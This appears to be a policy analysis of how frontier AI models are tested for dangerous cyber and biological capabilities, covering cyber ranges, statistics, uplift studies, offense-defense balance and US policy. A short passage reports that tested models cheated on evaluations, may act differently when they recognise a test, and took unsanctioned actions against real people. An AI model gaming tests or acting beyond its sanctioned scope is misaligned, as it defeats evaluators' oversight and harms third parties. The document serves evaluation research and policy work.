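The earlier ranges were fairly easy targets because they had weak defenses and UK AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find. UK AISI left no such route in the Zero Energy network, which it built with SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Each model's goal was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, and it received no hints about how to do so.

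A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that run with five months of human work, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the range, not completing it.

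UK AISI was particularly struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. A model that only applies known techniques should struggle against a network without known weaknesses, so this behavior could make a considerable difference against real targets.

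UK AISI itself gives most of the reasons to interpret the result cautiously. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it. UK AISI had also turned off an important Windows defense because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through.

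According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. UK AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. That seems reasonable, but the test network had a defense turned off and the attacker had a head start, so it was a softer target than the word "hardened" suggests.

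Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, concludes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Zero Energy didn't find this limit. Both findings may well be correct, because the two evaluators used different targets and perhaps different standards for calling a target hardened. An official would want to see how the targets differed before relying on either finding.

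The NCSC thinks the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But it considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. One good reason to think so is that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

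The test also shows how little time officials may have. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's safety documents on 17 November. Four days is enough for many 15-hour runs in parallel, but it leaves very little time to fix a setup error and start again. UK AISI plans to correct the error in this test in the next version of the range, which will test an attacker outside the network separately from one already inside.

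### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30 percent, but luck plays a large part in so small a sample. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For three successes in ten attempts, the formula gives a midpoint of about 0.36 and a margin of about 0.25, so the interval runs from about 11 percent to 60 percent. For six successes in ten, it runs from about 31 percent to 83 percent.

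The two intervals overlap a great deal. If the April and later checkpoints of Mythos Preview had been equally good, a gap of at least three successes between them would appear in about 26 percent of comparisons. The later checkpoint was probably better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but the scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence of improvement by themselves.

A rule with a fixed threshold can misclassify models when each is tested only a few times. Suppose a government decided to review every model that solves The Last Ones in at least half of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent should qualify, but about one time in six it would score four or fewer and escape review. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate as high as 28 percent. The classified test behind the US threshold for covered frontier models may have similar problems,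 but outsiders can't check.

Running more attempts would make the measurement more precise. It would take about 80 to measure a success rate of around 30 percent to within 10 points either way. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy, 80 attempts would cost about $13,000, a trivial amount for a decision that could cost a company hundreds of millions. Time and staff are more likely to run short than money. A cautious government could also apply its threshold to the top of the confidence interval rather than to the score, so that a model with three successes in ten would still get a review.

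These intervals account only for chance variation between attempts on one network. A model that solves Zero Energy every time might still fail on a network with different software, and to find out, UK AISI would have to build more ranges rather than run more attempts on the same one.

### Time horizons

Success rates also depend on how hard the tasks are, which makes it difficult to compare models from different years. UK AISI therefore estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate. The length is the time a human expert would need, and the model itself may be much faster or slower. UK AISI estimates horizons in four steps:

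1. It gives every task a length. For over a third of the tasks it has timed human experts, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates.
2. It runs each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, it estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time, which gives a doubling time.

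Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, which means UK AISI would expect it to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in the test.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Doubling every 8 months means growing about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every 4.7 months means growing about 5.9 times (2^(12/4.7)). In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and to more than an hour and a half at the second.

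The difference grows over longer periods. Going from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. A government that had used the November estimate to plan a two-year program to secure hospitals would have learned in February that it had ten months less.

The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When UK AISI left out models one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's similar estimates for software engineering use different tasks and imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Both sets of tasks are unlikely to be misleading in the same way.

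Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. In May, UK AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. In December, after Zero Energy, it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on UK AISI's research on doubling times when he warned members of parliament on 30 November that AI was approaching a "tipping point", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

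The test can no longer measure the best models well. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, which shows that its horizon is long, but it could be 15 hours or several weeks. Time horizons also cover a narrow set of skills in self-contained exercises, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do every 12-hour job that a hacker does.

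### What distorts the results

Some features of these tests make models look weaker than they are. The clearest case is the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens, which puts the limit at less than $6 per task. A criminal trying to get into a bank would presumably spend more. UK AISI knows this but keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and because without one the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but the results are a poor measure of a model's full ability. Even on the ranges, where the limit was 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

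Tooling has a similar effect. Models need software to run commands, keep notes and work through long tasks, and UK AISI uses a simple version when it measures time horizons. Attackers could build better software, or put a skilled person in charge of the model. UK AISI thinks either could have improved the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This is one reason it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

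A test becomes saturated when models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. This happened quickly to ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. When CAISI and UK AISI used it in July, the most capable models gained full control of the target on about half the tasks. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100 percent, by OpenAI's figures. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop might be because the training data included information about the older flaws, in which case the original score partly measured memory.

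Testers can guard against this by keeping their questions secret. In July, NIST launched a testing program that uses data it withholds from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But outside researchers can't check whether secret questions are any good.

Tests can also hide large differences between models that score near the maximum. On Irregular's single-skill tests of network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. But on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. This may be partly because small differences in reliability matter a lot over the many steps of a long attack, though GPT-6 Astra's ability to do original research probably explains more of the gap.

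Testing models without defenders makes them look stronger than they are. In a real company, an attacker who sets off alarms may lose access within minutes, but in UK AISI's ranges alarms have no consequences for the model. Irregular's results suggest that this difference is important. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent at evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, although it was better at attacking networks and exploiting flaws. Evasion may therefore be the skill that has improved least, and it is the one that Zero Energy did not test. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who escapes notice half the time can try more companies. UK AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges, and officials would probably learn more from those than from a harder break-in.

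Comparisons with human experts could overstate or understate a model's abilities, because UK AISI has timed only a few experts on its longest tasks and a different group might have been much faster or slower. If experts needed six hours for a task that UK AISI counts as twelve, the model's horizon on such tasks would be half as long as it seemed. An error that affected every task by the same factor would not change the doubling time, though, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

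Models can also get a good score by cheating, for instance by looking up a solution instead of working it out. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI found rule-breaking in all the leading models it examined. Testers therefore have to read the records of successful runs before counting them as successes. Models may behave differently when they recognize they are being tested. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that UK AISI said in August 2026 that agents it was testing had taken "unsanctioned" actions against real people and organizations.

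Officials can't calculate the net effect of these distortions. A model that fails a test may have been held back by token limits and simple tooling, so failure is poor evidence that it is safe. Success is poor evidence that the model could do the same to a well-run company, because the tests lack defenders. Test results are most useful for comparing models under identical conditions, which is how UK AISI could be confident that GPT-6 Astra was a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing exactly how dangerous either was.

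### Biology and chemistry

Testers can stage a fairly realistic cyberattack without hurting anyone, because a simulated network works much like a real one. They can't do the same for biological or chemical weapons, so they use substitutes and have to judge how much each one reveals about the actual danger.

The simplest substitute is a knowledge test. Testers ask a model difficult questions, often about planning experiments or working out why one failed, and compare its answers with those of experts. The virology test on which o3 beat 94 percent of experts is an example. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat with each new model. But laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, so someone with perfect instructions may still fail.

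Testers can get a bit closer to measuring a dangerous capability by having a model plan a harmless experiment that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Specialists then check whether the plan would work. This tests whether the model can combine what it knows into a workable plan, but not whether a beginner could follow that plan.

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people in practice. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same harmless task and deadline. One group can use the internet, while the other can use the internet and the model. Graders then score the work without knowing which group each volunteer was in. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the model is the most likely explanation for a large difference between their scores.

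UK AISI's December 2025 report found that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* described this slightly more cautiously, saying that some systems were bringing higher-level laboratory expertise within reach of laypeople. The models in the report are at least a year old, so the findings are not a reliable guide to what a beginner could do with help from a frontier model now.

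Like cyber range tests, uplift studies suffer from small samples, and recruiting more people is much harder than rerunning a model. Suppose that 5 of 20 volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 10 of 20 succeed with a model as well. The success rate has doubled, from 25 to 50 percent. But by the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about minus 4 to plus 54 percentage points, so the researchers can't rule out that the model made no difference. With 100 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 12 to 38 points, and they could be fairly confident that the model helped.

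The choice of volunteers also affects the measured uplift. A model might help a beginner a great deal without bringing them close to making a weapon, while a little help could be enough for a trained chemist who was stuck on one step. A study of students would detect the first effect but not the second. Volunteers may also be less determined than someone who wants to cause harm, or less practiced at getting good answers from a model, and either would make the measured uplift too low.

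Choosing a comparison group is also becoming harder. Search engines now include AI answers, and capable open-weight models are free to download, so "the internet alone" no longer means "without AI". Researchers could forbid the comparison group to use any AI, which would show how much AI helps in general, or allow the AI tools that anyone can already get, which would show how much the new model adds. An official deciding whether to hold back a particular model mainly needs the second measurement, but the first is more useful to a health agency deciding how much to spend on biodefense.

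Uplift studies are also slow. A laboratory study may take weeks or months, while UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials will often have to decide about a new model using its knowledge test results and an uplift study of its predecessor. If the new model does much better on the knowledge tests, they should assume that the old study understates how much the new model could help, though nobody can yet say by how much.

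## Judging whether a model helps attackers or defenders more

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It also wrote a program to exploit the flaw, which an attacker could have used to forge security certificates and put up a perfect copy of a bank's website. Because Anthropic was running the model, wolfSSL's developers got to fix the flaw first. A criminal could have used the model to do the same work and told nobody. The model's score on a capability test would have been the same in both cases.

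Officials therefore also need to judge the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a capability gives more advantage to attackers or to those protecting against them.

### What happens when both sides improve

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines the balance as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The paper examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more, which is roughly what happens when everyone gets a better model.

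They argue that extra investment tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because attackers can go around it. Extending the wall along the whole border closes the gap, so the second half adds much more protection than the first.

For software, they imagine a system with N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. Each flaw the attacker finds has a probability of (N − D)/N of being one the defender missed, so the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is:

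A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, this number rises until each side finds five, then falls, reaching zero when each finds all ten, as the middle column of the table shows.

The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the flaw is still a risk until someone fixes it. If defenders find D flaws but fix only a share f of them in time, the formula becomes A × (N − fD) ÷ N. The last column shows the results when f is a quarter.

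| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable by attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attacker if they fix a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 |

If defenders fix fewer than half of the flaws they find, the attacker's total never falls as both sides get better at finding them. Every improvement in flaw-finding then helps attackers, and defenders would do better to spend their next dollar on repairs.

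The original model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the second assumption is unfavorable to defenders. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when using similar tools, the attacker knows of fewer flaws that the defender hasn't found. In 2019 they considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They thought defenders would clearly benefit only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

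### From flaw to repaired system

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw. The attacker then has to write an exploit, while the defender has to write a patch (a correction to the software) and get it installed everywhere.

AI has sped up finding flaws. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and its engineers' improved techniques for steering them and filtering out noise, so a team that only buys access to a model should probably expect a smaller improvement.

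The effect is visible across the industry. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) notes that in the middle of the year FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast that about 66,000 flaws would be published in 2026. The count had passed 67,000 by mid-September, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

AI has also sped up exploit writing. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested this at Anthropic with flaws that developers had fixed but many users had not yet patched. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work backwards from the changes to the flaw. This used to require scarce experts and often took them weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

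The researchers gave several models 18 Firefox patches. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. An attacker who had started when Mozilla published that fix in its source code would have finished about 18 days before users could get the repaired browser. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the source code is secret, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $2,000 each.

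The model's own developer ran these tests, and the Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine by itself. Epoch AI, a research group, has since found something similar with GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August and that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A real attack also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, and neither experiment measured how much AI helps with those.

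The evidence on writing patches is mixed. Anthropic reports that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, often depends on volunteers. Its maintainers took two weeks on average to patch each serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

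Installing patches seems to have improved least. The median time to fully patch a flaw that attackers are known to be using rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which GitLab cites. Organizations completely fixed only 26 percent of these flaws. Even Microsoft's automated patching service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Medical devices and industrial equipment can take far longer to patch because their owners can't easily switch them off.

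AI has sped up both of the attacker's steps, while the defender's last step is still slow. This is less alarming if most flaws don't matter. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in October that most flaws "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He wants agencies to concentrate on systems exposed to the internet and flaws that attackers have used. He also said that attackers still get into critical infrastructure every day with familiar methods. But choosing which flaws to ignore takes skill, and it gets harder when AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

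### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. It depends partly on how much uplift the model gives an individual attacker, how many attackers would get that help, and how soon they would have got it elsewhere.

Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test, which covered 18 patches, allows a rough estimate of how much releasing a model would help attackers. Claude Opus 4.8, then available to the public, built two exploits with its safeguards off, while Mythos Preview built eight. By that comparison, releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards would have given attackers up to six more exploits. The real increase might have been larger, because attackers using Opus 4.8 would have had to get past its safeguards to build even two.

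By August the comparison had changed a lot. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. On this one skill, most of the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview had disappeared about four months after Anthropic announced it.

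A single benchmark can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on a broader index of cyber ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates used different tests and different open models, so they don't show whether the lag grew again after July.

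In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that restricting Mythos had become pointless because freely available models had caught up. That would be a good argument that permanent restrictions are futile, but a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time it gives them.

Marginal risk can also mislead officials who apply it to one release at a time. If five companies have similar models, each can truthfully argue that its own release adds little, even though attackers would be much worse off if none of the five were available. Officials could avoid this by also comparing today's risk with the risk a year ago. They could use that comparison to decide how much to spend on defense, but not whether to block a particular model.

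### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing's members were to use that time to repair important software before similar models became common. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They found that 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were serious.

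Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by then, only 75 had patches. Anthropic noted that most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

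By September, the 90 days had passed for the early reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public ledger with its claims. The company had counted 26,153 findings, but fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, which is still under 2 percent of the findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger.

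He also found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent as serious. This makes the low repair rate somewhat less worrying, since some of the unfixed flaws are probably minor. Another 18 flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but it is some evidence that different people are finding the same flaws, which favors defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

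The ledger covers open-source projects and contains little about the repairs partners made to their own products. Mozilla's experience suggests those repairs may well be Glasswing's main achievement. Overall, Glasswing seems to have given well-staffed companies a useful head start but left volunteers with a long queue of flaws to fix. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software.

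### The government's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The order, as published in the Federal Register, tasks it with coordinating the search for flaws in ordinary software, checking that they are real, and prioritizing and distributing patches. The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would cover dangerous model capabilities instead.

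The White House announced an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July but declined to say which companies were taking part, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) describes a tool that CISA and the Treasury launched in August to check incoming reports of flaws and remove duplicates before they enter CISA's existing disclosure system.

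The program could be quite useful because maintainers waste time on duplicate and mistaken reports. Luta Security, a vulnerability disclosure firm, argued in July that filtering these out first could turn AI noise into something defenders can use. But the program helps only if companies contribute what they find, and Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that getting them to do so could be one of its biggest challenges. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the exchange relies on liability protections in an information-sharing law, and that industry was setting up its own systems, including Athena, which involves Cisco and JPMorgan Chase.

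The clearinghouse's funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal year 2027. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, though the program could still help organizations decide what to patch first.

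There is little evidence yet of how well Gold Eagle works. In late October, Gazlay said it was still preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Judging Gold Eagle would require knowing how many serious flaws it got fixed and how much sooner than the existing system would have fixed them, not just how many cases it handled.

### Illustration: how much early access helps

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and a comparable open-weight model arrives six months later whatever anyone does. Defenders who have the developer's model can write patches at once and install them at a steady pace over four months. Attackers can exploit the remaining flaws as soon as they get either model.

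If defenders start e months before attackers, a share (4 − e)/4 of systems is still unpatched when attackers start. That share falls to zero over the remaining 4 − e months, so systems are exposed for an average of (4 − e)²/8 months.

| Policy | Attackers get the capability | Defenders finish installing | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | Month 0 | Month 4 | 2 months |
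| Defenders get it one month early | Month 1 | Month 4 | 1.1 months |
| Defenders get it two months early | Month 2 | Month 4 | 0.5 months |
| Defenders get it four months early | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| Nobody gets it | Month 6 | Month 10 | 2 months |

The first month of early access removes 44 percent of the exposure, because that is when the most systems are unpatched. Early access beyond four months adds nothing. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't reduce the exposure unless defenders use the six months to prepare in some other way. Installing patches in one month instead of four would cut the exposure to half a month even with immediate release, the same result as two months of early access.

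The six-month lag matters much more when finding flaws and writing patches also take time. If those steps take three months, installation runs from month 3 to month 7. Even if the developer never releases its model publicly, the average system is exposed for about four days if the open-weight model arrives in month 6, and for about 34 days if it arrives in month 4, the low end of UK AISI's July estimate. If it arrives in month 7, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate, no systems are exposed.

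In practice, only selected defenders get a head start through early access to a model, and some systems never get patched. Publishing a patch also lets attackers use models they already have to find the flaw, so unpatched systems can be exposed during the head start. The executive order's window of up to 30 days comes before trusted partners get a model, so it gives software makers extra time to patch only if officials pass on what they find.

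### Why biology is different

A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested for safety, manufactured and given to people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating half the world took more than a year after that.

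With a six-month lag, early access would therefore help much less in biology. An open-weight model could be released before the first dose was ready. Defenders also might not know which pathogen to prepare for, whereas they can examine code for software flaws. Finding a software flaw lets defenders patch it, but finding a new way to cause disease doesn't let them remove it, so a research program modeled on Glasswing could create dangerous knowledge without a matching defense.

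Some biological defenses, such as better ventilation, stockpiles of protective equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders, work against many pathogens. Governments can start on these without access to the newest model. For a model with dangerous biological abilities, the case for lasting safeguards is therefore stronger than the case for giving defenders a short head start.

### Whether AI favors defenders

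Perhaps the most general argument for calm is that new technologies have seldom changed the balance between attackers and defenders much. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues this partly from the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that such deaths do not measure the balance. They also depend on how often people choose to fight, for example, so a steady death rate could hide a large change in how easy attacks are.

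The better argument that models help defenders more applies only to software. Software makers can search their code for flaws before they release it, and so before attackers can. They can also fix a flaw for every user with a single update, and rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole types of error. Anthropic expects important code to become much harder to attack. Mozilla's results make this plausible for a company that controls its own code and updates its users automatically.

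The main argument that models help attackers more is that an attacker needs only one way in and can pick the organization that patches most slowly. Developers also keep adding new code, so defenders may never find nearly all the vulnerabilities. Even if they eventually do, attackers could cause serious harm in the years before then.

Both arguments can be right, because the balance depends on who is defending. Today's models probably help Mozilla more than they help the people attacking Firefox, and probably help criminals more than they help a small hospital with equipment it can't update. Knowing how many hospitals could install an urgent patch within a week would be very useful to officials deciding about a new model.

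## From test results to a release decision

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a procedure for deciding about a new model. Section 3, which covers frontier models in roughly one page, gives officials a way to find out whether a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, but no rule for what to do if it does.

### What section 3 sets up

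Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a classified cyber test used to identify "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

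Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of the designation instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The choice makes sense because the NSA knows a great deal about what real attacks require. But CAISI has no named role in the designation, despite its experience testing models, and its parent agency, NIST, only advises on the design of the process.

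The framework is voluntary and gives developers three options. While a model is in development, they can ask the government whether it qualifies as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

The last paragraph of section 3 rules out using it to create a mandatory license or clearance. If the NSA's director found that a model was far above the threshold, the developer could still release it the next day without breaking the order. To stop the release, the government would need another power, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5.

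Designation can also help a model reach defenders. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### When the 30 days run

The 30 days in the order come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service correctly summarizes it. Many accounts instead describe them as a period before public release, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

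The difference could be a month or more. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, government testers could have the model from 2 August. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, the testers would get it on 1 September, the same day as the partners, and could not warn anyone before the model left the company.

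The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave testers three days would still comply with the order. The order is written for a launch in stages, so it is unclear how it applies to a developer that skips the partners and releases to everyone at once.

### The framework finished in August

The White House met its 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It had still not published the framework by mid-October, although the order classifies only the benchmark and its threshold.

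Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who had been briefed on the White House meetings. They said that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). In September, another source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

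With a fixed threshold, more models qualify every year, and the NSA could end up with a long queue. A threshold set relative to the state of the art keeps the number manageable, but a model that would have alarmed officials in April might escape review in December because better ones exist. The order seems to call for a fixed threshold, while the reported definition seems closer to a relative one, and outsiders can't tell how the two fit together.

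In September, companies also did not know some practical details, such as how to approach the government and who would review their models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that outsiders did not know which trusted partners would get early access, or whether these could include foreign governments.

Six companies then signed the separate accord on independent auditors on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump described it as self-policing. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The accord covers how companies check their own models, but not when the government should ask for one to be held back.

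Before the August briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the reviews already under way. If so, what happened to GPT-5.6 is the best public guide to how the framework works.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

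On 24 June, Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. By the next day, news outlets had reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

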